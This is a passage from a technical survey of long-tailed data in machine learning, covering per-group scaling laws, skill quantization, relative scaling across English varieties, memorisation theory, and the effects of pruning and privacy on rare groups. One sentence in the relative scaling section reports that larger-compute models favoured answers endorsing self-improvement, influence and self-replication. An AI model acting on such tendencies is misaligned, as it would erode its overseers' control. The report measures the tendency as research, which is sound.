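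Grouping by algorithm raises the same problem. Zhu and colleagues note that k-means, a common clustering method, tends to return clusters of similar size. Their own method, which selects clusters to maximize object detection accuracy, produced a few large clusters and many small ones, though no rule required this. But it chose each cluster's size from six options (50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600), so very unequal sizes were always likely. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other data or criteria might not give a long tail.

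The ranking can also change with what one counts. Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, recorded 87 mealtimes of 14 infants and compared how often the infants saw 40 kinds of object with how often they heard the names. The correlation was −0.25 and not statistically significant. Tables and windows were often in view, while many of the most frequently named things were foods. The correlation is probably lower because they included only kinds that were among the 25 most seen or the 25 most named. Even so, an object in the head of one distribution can clearly be in the tail of the other.

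These examples undermine any claim about the exact shape of a curve. The same problem affects the two-thirds figure from Udandarao and colleagues, because their concept list includes classes from specialised tests on bird species, car models and aircraft types. A list that drew on more such tests would probably have a larger share of nearly absent concepts, even if the training data stayed the same.

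The objection is much weaker against the claim that particular groups are rare. Dividing English into forty equal parts would remove the spike at the top of the language curve, but it would not add any Khmer text. The number of examples in a group does not depend on how we divide the rest of the data. If people care about a group because, for example, they speak that language or treat that disease, its scarcity is not an artefact of the grouping.

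The skew appears across different ways of collecting data, including pictures from photographers and video from cameras on infants' hats. The four datasets that Udandarao and colleagues used for their CLIP models were filtered very differently, and one excluded proper names, yet the correlations between their concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. This agreement shows that ordinary filtering leaves the tail in place, but not that the world outside the internet has the same tail, since all four datasets came from the internet. Balanced collections such as COCO took deliberate work, and Tang and colleagues found that attributes stay long-tailed even when the classes are balanced.

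Errors in the data can also look like rare groups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that researchers often group together as "the tail": rare classes, valid but unusual examples within a class, and noise such as wrong labels. Frequency counts alone cannot distinguish them. In the image-text datasets, the image and caption shared no concept in 5% to 36% of pairs. When a concept has only a handful of matches among millions of pairs, a few tagging errors can make up much of its count.

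## How error on a group falls with data and scale

Image models may do badly on eggnog and wormsnakes simply because rare groups have fewer training examples. How much of the problem this explains depends on how quickly error on a group falls as its examples increase, and on whether examples from other groups can substitute for them.

### A group's own examples and everyone else's

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the loss on group g as a sum of three terms. If n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups together, then

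$$L_g\approx A_g\,n_g^{-u_g}+B_g\,n^{-v_g}+\delta_g$$

The first term falls only as the group's own examples increase, while the second falls as examples from any group increase. The third is the error that remains no matter how much data is added. B_g is zero if developers train a separate model for each group, and A_g is zero if group membership makes no difference to the task.

Linear regression provides a case that one can solve exactly. Suppose two groups share the same d weights on the inputs, but each has its own intercept, a constant that the model adds to every prediction. If the noise in the labels has variance σ², the expected squared error on group g is roughly

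$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n_g}+\frac{d}{n}\right)$$

All examples help to estimate the weights, but only a group's own examples help to estimate its intercept. Suppose d = 100 and a rare group has 13 examples. In a dataset of 1,000, uncertainty in the weights adds about 10% to the error and uncertainty in the intercept adds 7.7%, so more data from the other group would still help considerably. In a dataset of 100,000, the weights add only 0.1%, while the intercept still adds 7.7%. More data from the other group would then barely reduce the error, but 13 more examples from the rare group would nearly halve the remaining excess error.

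Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets with two groups each: animals and vehicles in photographs, older and younger patients in skin-lesion images, history and fantasy in book reviews, two education levels in online-course records, and women and men in census data. For each dataset, they trained models on 124 combinations of group sizes with ten random seeds, which gave 1,240 points for a least-squares fit. They left out runs in which either group fell below a minimum size, set between 50 and 2,500 examples depending on the dataset, so the fits are not a guide to groups with only a dozen examples.

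For animals and vehicles, the fitted B_g was essentially zero, so photographs of one group did nothing for the other. In the course records and census data, the total number of examples mattered more than the group's own. The skin-lesion images had one group of each kind. There the loss is 1 minus the AUC, and the fitted curves are about 0.61 n_g^(−0.20) for patients aged 55 and over, and 0.26 n_g^(−0.13) + 0.61 n^(−0.30) for younger ones. (This treats the published coefficients as plain multipliers, which matches the plotted losses; squaring them, as the paper's notation suggests, does not.)

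| Training images | Loss, 55 and over | Loss, under 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from each age group | 0.176 | 0.193 |
| 1,000 more from the other age group | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 more from the same age group | 0.141 | 0.163 |

Images of older patients help performance on younger patients about half as much as images of younger patients do. Matching the last row with older patients' images alone would take about 4,150 of them instead of 1,000. No number of them would bring the loss below 0.116, because that part of the loss depends on the 500 images of younger patients.

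These numbers are only illustrative, because quite different parameter values fit the data about equally well. In one trial, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to predict which mix of 40,000 new reviews would give the lowest worst-group loss. Over ten repeats, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

The formula also implies that extra data never hurts performance, but sometimes it does. In a larger collection of skin-lesion images, the SONIC study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All the SONIC images were benign, and coloured dots made them easy to recognise. Leaving them out of training raised the AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

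### What the mix of groups does to the average

Suppose the first term dominates and every group has the same coefficient A and exponent u. If the dataset grows while the mix stays fixed, n_g is p_g times n, and the loss on group g is A times p_g^(−u) times n^(−u). Every group's loss then falls by the same factor, so the absolute gap between groups shrinks but the ratio of their losses doesn't change. With u = 0.5, a group with a hundredth as much data as another has ten times its loss at any dataset size.

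Changing the mix does alter the ratio. One more example from group g lowers the average loss by an amount proportional to p_g A_g n_g^(−(u+1)), where p_g is the group's share of the population that will use the model. At the best mix this amount must be the same for every group, since otherwise swapping an example from one group for an example from another would help. Solving for the training shares q_g gives Rolf and colleagues' allocation formula:

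$$q_g^{*}=\frac{(p_g A_g)^{1/(1+u)}}{\sum_h (p_h A_h)^{1/(1+u)}}$$

The power 1/(1+u) is less than one, so it shrinks the differences between groups. When the coefficients are equal, any group with less than an equal share of the population should get at least its population share of the training data, even if only the average error matters. If the population follows a power law with exponent alpha, the best training mix also follows a power law, with the lower exponent alpha/(1+u).

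This example again uses 1,000 groups and 100,000 examples, with alpha = 1. It sets u = 0.5, which is within the range of 0.02 to 0.54 for the fitted exponents on a group's own examples in the five datasets. The losses below are multiples of the loss on a group with 100 examples, calculated without floors or sharing between groups.

| Training mix | Examples, rank 1 | Examples, rank 1,000 | Average loss | Loss on rarest group |
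|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the population | 13,359 | 13 | 0.71 | 2.74 |
| Best for the average | 3,629 | 36 | 0.61 | 1.66 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A flatter power law gives a lower average loss than either the natural skew or an equal mix. An equal mix is best for the rarest group, but its average loss is 40% higher than the natural skew's. So even in a model where rare groups suffer only from a lack of examples, balanced data would be a poor choice for anyone who cares mainly about the average. In the real datasets, however, which had only two groups each, average loss barely changed over the middle range of mixes, while the losses on the two groups could change considerably.

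### Skills learned in order of frequency

A dataset is harder to divide into groups when the task is to predict text, because this draws on a huge number of facts and abilities. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats each fact or ability, such as continuing a numbered sequence, as a separate unit called a quantum. The examples that need a given quantum form a group.

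The model assumes that a network learns each skill either completely or not at all, and that it learns the most useful skills first. It also assumes that the frequencies with which prediction requires these skills follow a power law, so that the skill of rank k has frequency p_k = k^(−alpha)/Z, with alpha above 1.

Suppose that each example needs one skill, and that a network learns a skill once it has T examples of it. In a dataset of n examples, the skill of rank k appears about n times p_k times. Setting this equal to T gives the rank K of the last skill learned, the frontier:

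$$K=\left(\frac{n}{TZ}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Let the loss be b on examples whose skill the network lacks and a on the rest. The average loss is then a plus (b − a) times the total frequency of the skills beyond the frontier. Replacing that sum by an integral gives

$$L(n)\approx a+\frac{b-a}{Z(\alpha-1)}\,K^{-(\alpha-1)},\qquad L(n)-a\;\propto\; n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$$

With alpha = 2 and T = 100, this works out as follows.

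| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples that need an unlearned skill | Loss on the 1,000th skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 24 | 2.5% | b |
| 10 million | 246 | 0.25% | b |
| 1 billion | 2,465 | 0.025% | a |

Each hundredfold increase in data cuts the average excess loss tenfold. The average falls smoothly because each new skill accounts for only a small share of the examples. But the loss on the 1,000th skill stays flat until the dataset reaches about 164 million examples, and then drops all at once.

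Michaud and colleagues compare this with an earlier model by Marcus Hutter, in which one example is enough to learn a feature. In Hutter's model, the excess loss is proportional to the total probability of groups not seen in training, which the Good–Turing formula estimates.

Model size sets a second limit. If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for only about N/C skills, however much data it gets. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses a version in which each task has its own threshold T_k, so a network needs at least T_k/p_k training tokens (words or pieces of words) to learn it. A task that is both hard (high T_k) and rare (low p_k) is therefore delayed for two reasons. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that repeating text creates no new rare skills, so the amount of distinct text and model size jointly limit learning.

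To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even, and extra bits identify the subtask. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with alpha = 1.4. In small networks, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The sudden drops came roughly in order of subtask frequency.

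The evidence from real language models was weaker. In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes, average loss fell as model size to the power −0.083, which implies an alpha of about 1.08 for the skills. Michaud and colleagues then looked for the skills by clustering 10,000 token predictions by how each would change the smallest model's parameters in training. The cluster sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, which the researchers considered uncertain by 0.2 or more. The loss on most tokens also fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This could mean that most tokens depend on several skills, or that learning does not happen in discrete steps. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness probably their "riskiest" assumption.

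### Tests and revisions of the skills model

The steps do seem to exist in large language models. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens over more than 110 training runs, with up to 6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. A token's loss typically stayed high, fell within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned later. This heavy-tailed spread of learning times was enough to reconstruct the smooth average curve. However, a token can be learned late because it is hard, so the result does not establish that rarity sets the order.

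Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, trained models of several sizes on facts about individuals, controlling how often each individual appeared so that the frequencies followed a power law. Small models learned only the most frequent facts. Each model size had a frequency threshold below which the model failed to learn facts even after ample training. The limit for the rarest facts was therefore model capacity and not just the number of examples.

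In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks, such as modular addition on arbitrary tokens, into the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 instances per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could solve instances not in the training data.

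They support interference as the explanation. A rare example moves the parameters towards solving its task, but in a small model the updates for common tasks undo that change before the next rare example arrives. A large model has enough capacity to learn both tasks. To check this, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare examples fixed and delivered them in clumps with longer gaps between them. Longer gaps led to higher loss on the rare task. A simple count of examples, like the threshold T, therefore omits an important factor, which is how the examples are spaced during training.

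Huang and colleagues also revise the order of learning. In a simplified version with 32 regression tasks, the order in which the network learns features depends on the task's frequency times the feature's strength, meaning how much of the task the feature accounts for. A feature of strength 0.5 in a task that makes up 1% of the data scores 0.005. A feature of strength 0.01 in a task that makes up 10% scores 0.001, so the network learns the rarer task's feature first. Rarity delays learning, but the network can still learn a few strong features of a rare task before the fine details of a common one. Huang and colleagues did not test larger or over-trained language models, and they present their account as one of several complementary explanations of scaling.

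A more basic objection is that the skills model treats skills as independent, while sentences are built from phrases and phrases from words. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial languages with a layered grammar in which some rules are much more common than others. The error in classifying whole sequences eventually fell at the rate (alpha − 1)/alpha, as in the skills model. But for next-token prediction, which is what language models do, the overall rate depended on the layers of the grammar and not on alpha. The smooth fall of language-model loss is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a power law over skills.

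*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) similarly criticizes the skills model for leaving out how skills depend on and combine with one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys rival accounts, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A rare skill could then be learned sooner than its frequency suggests if most of its prerequisites are common. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. If so, they would make some progress on rare skills earlier than the skills model predicts.

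### Relative scaling laws

Larger models close the gaps between some real groups but not others. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models with computing budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. They trained 85 on each of three collections of text: CommonPile, which is openly licensed; DCLM Baseline, which contains filtered web pages; and Nemotron-CC, which mixes web pages with synthetic rewordings. At each budget they tried different combinations of model size and amount of text and used the best one.

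If the error on each group falls as a power of compute F, so that E = cF^(−β), the ratio between a group's error and that of a reference group is also a power of compute:

$$G(F)=\frac{E_{\text{group}}(F)}{E_{\text{ref}}(F)}=\gamma\,F^{\,\beta_{\text{ref}}-\beta_{\text{group}}}$$

The constant γ describes the initial disparity. The exponent is negative when the group improves faster than the reference, which narrows the gap if the group started behind. It is positive when the group improves more slowly.

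They first applied this to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using science and technical subjects (STEM) as the reference. The table shows the excess loss over STEM at the smallest and largest budgets.

| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | 29% to under 5% | 16% to under 5% | 19% to under 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | 21% to 12% | 8% to 2% | 4% to none |
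| Nemotron-CC | 21% to 4% | 9% to none | 8% to none |

Every gap narrowed, although the three collections of text differ considerably in which subjects they favour.

The second comparison used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for each national variety. Held and colleagues measured how well the models predicted the written texts. Loss fell for every variety, but the gaps to US English went in different directions:

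| Variety | Change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 points |
| Singapore | roughly flat, 0 to 0.1 points |
| Nigeria | widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | widened by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

As a result, the ranking of the English varieties can change with scale. Models trained on DCLM Baseline predicted Sri Lankan English better than Canadian English with little compute, but worse above about 3 × 10^19 operations. A test at a single model size would not show this change.

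The slopes correlated with the number of English speakers online in each country when the corpus was compiled, with R between 0.82 and 0.84 depending on the training text. Countries with ten times as many speakers tended to have slopes about 0.3 to 0.4 points better. The initial gaps had no clear relation to the number of speakers. The correlation with the slopes fits the idea that groups with less text improve more slowly, but it covers only ten varieties, and the number of speakers online is only a rough measure of how much training text came from each country.

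A third case study compared risky behaviours instead of groups of people. With more compute, models gave more probability to answers that favour self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but mostly not to answers that favour scheming or resisting correction.

Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately for the varieties of English. Enlarging the model with a fixed amount of text shifted the gaps much as before. Adding text to a model of 40 million parameters lowered every loss but left the relative gaps almost unchanged. Rolf and colleagues' formula gives the same result when the mix is fixed and all groups share the same exponent. A developer who collects more of the same text should therefore not expect the rarer varieties to catch up. Larger models can widen a gap, possibly because their extra capacity goes first to the more common skills they have not yet learned,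 which may help Canadian readers before Nigerian ones, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Reading a relative gap when every error falls

The relative gap between two groups can widen while the model improves for both. Suppose the loss on US English falls from 1.00 to 0.70 and the loss on another variety falls from 1.04 to 0.735. The relative gap grows from 4% to 5%, but the absolute gap shrinks from 0.040 to 0.035. Held and colleagues prefer ratios because, when losses are low, a small absolute difference can go with a large difference in what a model can do. They acknowledge that the link between this kind of loss and usefulness to people is not well understood.

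Ratios can also mislead when losses have different floors. Some text is inherently harder to predict, for instance because it contains more unfamiliar names, and no model can remove that part of the loss. For example, the floor might be 0.50 for US English and 0.55 for another variety, with a further 0.50 of avoidable loss on each. If training removes four fifths of the avoidable loss on both, the losses fall from 1.00 and 1.05 to 0.60 and 0.65. The relative gap grows from 5% to 8.3% even though the model has learned both varieties equally well. The relative law has no floor term, so its slope would make improvement on the second variety look slower. Different floors could account for part of the differences in slope, but they would not obviously explain why the slopes follow the number of speakers online.

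The budgets span only a factor of 100, and over that range the gap for Nigeria widened by between 0.6 and 1.6 points. Extending such trends to much larger models is risky. On CommonPile, the humanities gap fell from 29% to at most 5%. If the same power law held for another factor of 100, humanities loss would end up about 15% below STEM loss or lower still, and nothing about the subjects gives a reason to expect that. Wang and colleagues trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that used about 27 times as much compute as the largest budget in Held and colleagues' study, and leading commercial models use many thousands of times more. If learning does proceed in steps, a group whose gap widens at small scale could also catch up abruptly once models learn the skills it requires.

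## Memorisation of rare examples

Some groups are so rare that a model sees only one example of them in training. Under an open-ended power law with alpha = 2, half of the groups in a sample appear only once. Modern networks fit almost every training example, including mislabelled ones, and still predict well on new data. Traditional statistical advice is not to bend a model to fit one odd example, because the example may be an error. Feldman argues that when data are heavy-tailed, the most accurate learners have to fit even the odd examples.

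### Useful and useless single examples

In a dataset of n examples, a group with frequency about 1/n often appears exactly once. If nothing else in the data reveals the group's label, fitting that example lets the model label the whole group correctly instead of guessing, which raises accuracy by up to about 1/n. A far rarer group, an outlier, can also appear once, but fitting its example barely improves accuracy. With only one example from a group, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases.

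An extreme case adapted from Feldman has 100,000 training examples and two possible labels, with a coin flip deciding each group's label. Half of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 groups, each with frequency 1 in 100,000. The other half is spread evenly over 5 billion groups, each with frequency 1 in 10 billion. In a typical sample, about 18,400 groups of the first kind and 50,000 of the second appear exactly once. Ignoring all of these examples and guessing their groups' labels lowers accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. Ignoring only those of the second kind would lower it by about 0.00025 points, but the learner can't tell which ones they are. The best it can do is fit all 68,400, although nearly three quarters of them add almost nothing to accuracy.

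### The lower bound on error

In Feldman's basic model each group is a single item with one label, and the learner does not know in advance which items are common. For items that appear exactly once, the theorem gives

$$\text{err}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[U_1],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[a^2(1-a)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[a(1-a)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here err(A) is the expected error of learning algorithm A on new examples, and opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could achieve with the same data. U₁ is the number of items that appear once in training and that the trained model gets wrong. The variable a is the frequency of a randomly chosen item. An item of frequency a appears exactly once with probability na(1 − a)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the items that appeared once. Getting one of them wrong adds τ₁ to the expected error on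 average, because the model will be wrong every time the item comes up again.

Feldman's main example has 50,000 items, whose frequencies follow a power law with alpha = 1, and n = 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples, or 8,500, are the only example of their item. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest item. Getting all of them wrong would add 8 percentage points. Guessing among ten equally likely labels is right a tenth of the time, so it would add about 7 points. Items missing from the sample add another 15 points, even for the best algorithm.

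The accuracy lost by ignoring single examples depends on how much probability lies in groups with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman shows that without such groups the loss is almost zero, even when there are many single examples. In the earlier case of 1,000 groups and 100,000 examples, the formula gives a loss close to zero at alpha = 1, where almost every group has several examples. At alpha = 2 the loss is only about 0.1 points, because the groups with one example hold so little probability. A power law therefore makes memorisation important for average accuracy only when the dataset is also small relative to the number of groups.

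The argument also applies to noisy labels. The model should fit the label on a subgroup's only example if that label is more likely to be right than any other label, though the benefit shrinks as the label becomes less reliable. But fitting a wrong label in a large group can do harm, and the model can learn the right answer from the group's other examples.

### A definition of memorisation

A model can get a training example right because it learned from similar examples, without memorising anything. Feldman's definition therefore compares training with and without the example:

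$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

S is the dataset, x_i and y_i are the input and label of its i-th example, and h is the model the algorithm produces. For the second term, the algorithm trains on the dataset without example i. The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. If models predict an example's label correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% of the time when not, its memorisation score is 0.8.

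The average memorisation score over a dataset equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from a negligible difference in dataset size. On Waterbirds, that gap was 2.7 percentage points overall and 40 points for waterbirds on land. If the training and test photographs within each group are alike, the average score is about 0.03 overall and about 0.4 for the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land.

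### Testing the theory on image datasets

Measuring these scores directly would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data and compared the models trained on a given image with those trained without it. They used the same models to estimate each training image's influence on each test image, which is how much more often models classified the test image correctly when their training data included the training image. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet.

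About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised images include mislabelled and ambiguous ones that probably contribute little to accuracy.

The theory also predicts that some memorised training images each help the model classify a few specific test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

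| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.3%) | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000) lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 paired test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. The removed images therefore helped almost entirely with a small set of similar test images.

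Some of the effect comes from how people collected the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4, which make up less than a fifth of the total, are nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. The experiment also did not count groups. Feldman and Zhang judged by eye that the paired images were similar and unusual. The results therefore show that memorising particular images helps, but they support the role of group frequency only indirectly.

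### Assumptions and limits

A training photograph is unlikely to reappear in a test set, so a model's answers on exactly those photographs could change without affecting its test accuracy. Fitting an example matters only if it also changes predictions for the rest of the group. Feldman calls this effect "coupling". Its strength, between 0 and 1, multiplies the accuracy lost by not fitting, so at a strength of 0.5 the 7 points in the main example become 3.5. Coupling is strong for a method that copies the label of the nearest training example, provided the groups are well separated. Feldman also proves coupling for some linear classifiers, but for deep networks it remains a plausible assumption.

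The theory also applies only when a rare group's labels cannot be learned from other groups. A model can learn to label waterbirds on land from photos of waterbirds over water, because the birds look similar in both settings. When groups share useful features like this, limiting memorisation can even help the rare ones. Sagawa and colleagues found that strong regularisation, which discourages close fitting to the training data, improved worst-group accuracy when combined with group DRO.

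Feldman's bound limits how well a learner can do without memorising, but does not guarantee that memorising will succeed. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) prove both a limit and a guarantee for a simple case. The positive class forms a cluster around a point μ. Most of the negative class lies around −μ, but a rare part lies around 3μ, so no straight boundary separates the classes. If p is the share of negatives in the main cluster, a linear classifier's error cannot fall much below (1 − p)/2, however far apart the clusters are. With p = 0.9, that is 5%, equivalent to misclassifying the whole rare cluster. A classifier that can fit the rare cluster separately brings its error close to zero when the clusters are far apart.

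However, the rare cluster can contain many examples. In a dataset of 10,000, it would have about 500, and removing any one of them would hardly change the classifier. The result therefore supports giving a model enough capacity for rare groups, but it does not show that the model must memorise individual examples.

Near-optimal learners may also have to store details that are irrelevant to the task. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) studies groups of bit strings in which some bits are fixed for the whole group and the rest are random. Suppose a group fixes 250 of 1,000 bits. After one example, any of the 1,000 bits could be fixed, so a learner has to store them all to recognise the group. A second example narrows the candidates to about 625, because about half of the 750 random bits match by chance. After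 ten examples, only one or two random bits are likely to remain among the candidates.

Brown and colleagues prove that, for tasks like this, any learner with near-optimal accuracy must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the whole dataset, most of it irrelevant. Their proof assumes that the groups are independent, which is unrealistic for language or images, but they expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption. The result requires many groups with a single example, but not a power law. This creates a privacy risk because the details that the model must store come from the most unusual people.

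### Compression and rare classes

If accuracy on rare groups depends on memorisation, limiting memorisation should reduce their accuracy more than that of common groups. Feldman calculates the effect of a limit for two populations, each with ten possible labels and 5,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow a power law with alpha = 1. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points for the population with 50,000 training examples and by 3.5 points for the one with 10,000.

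Pruning, which removes parameters from a network to make it smaller, is one such limit. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed 90% of the weights in ImageNet models, which lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. For 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed significantly more or less than average. Storing the weights less precisely, as 8-bit integers, had this effect on 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method. At the 5% significance level they used, about 50 classes would be expected to show such a difference by chance.

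ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so class frequency cannot explain these differences. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of images, including ones on which pruning changed the models' usual answer. Of the images where the answer changed, 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images in each case. Difficulty and label errors therefore account for some of the apparent damage to the tail.

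*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on frequency. The study pruned networks trained on chest X-rays, where the largest class had 507 times as many training images as the smallest, and on skin-lesion images, where it had 54 times as many. Rarer classes generally needed less pruning than common ones to lose a fifth of their average precision, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. This held for all four pruning methods, but the size of the loss varied greatly between methods. Rare diseases may also be harder to recognise, and the study did not separate this from the effect of frequency by changing how common the same disease was in the training data.

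### Privacy and rare groups

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. For two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set O of possible results,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]+\delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Feldman shows that when the other data do not reveal a single example's label, and ten labels are equally likely, the average chance of predicting the right one is at most e^ε/10 plus δ, or about 27% at ε = 1. The same reasoning gives a limit of 74% for a group with two examples and no limit below 100% for a group with three.

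In practice the harm extends to much larger groups. DP-SGD, the usual algorithm, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the sum. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested it on MNIST after cutting the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500.

| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
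| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Each batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Their gradients were much larger than those of other digits, so clipping shrank them more, and the noise then obscured much of what remained. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s only to 93%. At ε = 6.23, Feldman's limit does not restrict accuracy even for a single example, so the 20-point loss comes from how DP-SGD works and is not an unavoidable result of privacy.

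Factors other than group size also affect how much accuracy a group loses under private training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private models still did well on reptiles, a relatively rare class in a set of wildlife photographs. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a loss of 68 points for an underrepresented class and 7 for well-represented ones. However, it also finds that the minority does not always lose more on two tabular datasets, Adult and Dutch. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, attributes unequal losses to imbalance, clipping, and differences in the strength of each group's features.

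Giving rare groups more weight is harder under DP-SGD because clipping can undo the weighting. If the clipping limit is 1 and the algorithm multiplies a gradient of length 1 by ten, clipping returns it to length 1. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) instead proposes ASC, a method that draws more examples from groups with high loss and adjusts each group's clipping limit so that every group keeps the same privacy guarantee. The table compares ASC with DP-SGD and with simple reweighting at ε = 1.

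| Worst-group accuracy | DP-SGD | Reweighting | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with few 8s | 20.4% | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| CelebA | 16.7% | 28.3% | 64.4% |
| Bank fraud | 0.9% | 44.9% | 46.3% |

ASC also had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets. But that average weights every group equally, so it does not show whether accuracy fell on the natural mix, where common groups dominate.

Even the smallest MNIST group had 474 examples. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues note that privacy limits how much a very small group can contribute to each training step, so larger groups may overwhelm its contribution. For a group with a single example, the 27% limit at ε = 1 applies to any private algorithm, however it samples or clips.

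## Shortcuts learned from common groups

A model can fail on a rare group because it has too few examples of that group, or because it learned a spurious correlation, or shortcut, from the common groups. On the Waterbirds dataset, a model that classifies birds by background alone correctly labels every bird on its usual background but mislabels every waterbird on land. Adding more photographs of waterbirds over water would not correct these errors.

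### A linear example

Networks that fit every training example, including the exceptions, can still rely on such a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain this with a linear classifier. A simplified version of their setting has 1,000 training photographs, with label y = 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Each photograph has three kinds of feature:

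- The core feature c, the bird itself, equals y plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Its sign alone gives the right label 84% of the time.
- The spurious feature s, the background, is 1 for water and −1 for land, with no noise. It equals y in 950 photographs and −y in the other 50, the exceptions.
- Each photograph also has a private feature, which is 1 for that photograph and 0 for all others. These stand for the irrelevant details that let a large model memorise single examples.

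The classifier gives photograph i the score

$$f(x_i)=w_c\,c_i+w_s\,s_i+v_i$$

where v_i is the weight on its private feature. Suppose training must bring every photograph to a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Many sets of weights do this, and gradient descent on the usual logistic loss tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

With the background alone (w_s = 1), all 950 ordinary photographs reach the required score. Each exception scores 1 on the wrong side, so it needs a private weight of size 2. The sum of squared weights is 1 + 50 × 4 = 201. With the core feature alone, noise leaves many photographs below the required score, including ordinary ones. Even at the best core weight, about 0.67, about 690 photographs need private weights, and the sum is about 463. Memorising 50 exceptions therefore gives a smaller sum of squared weights than making small corrections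 to 690 photographs.

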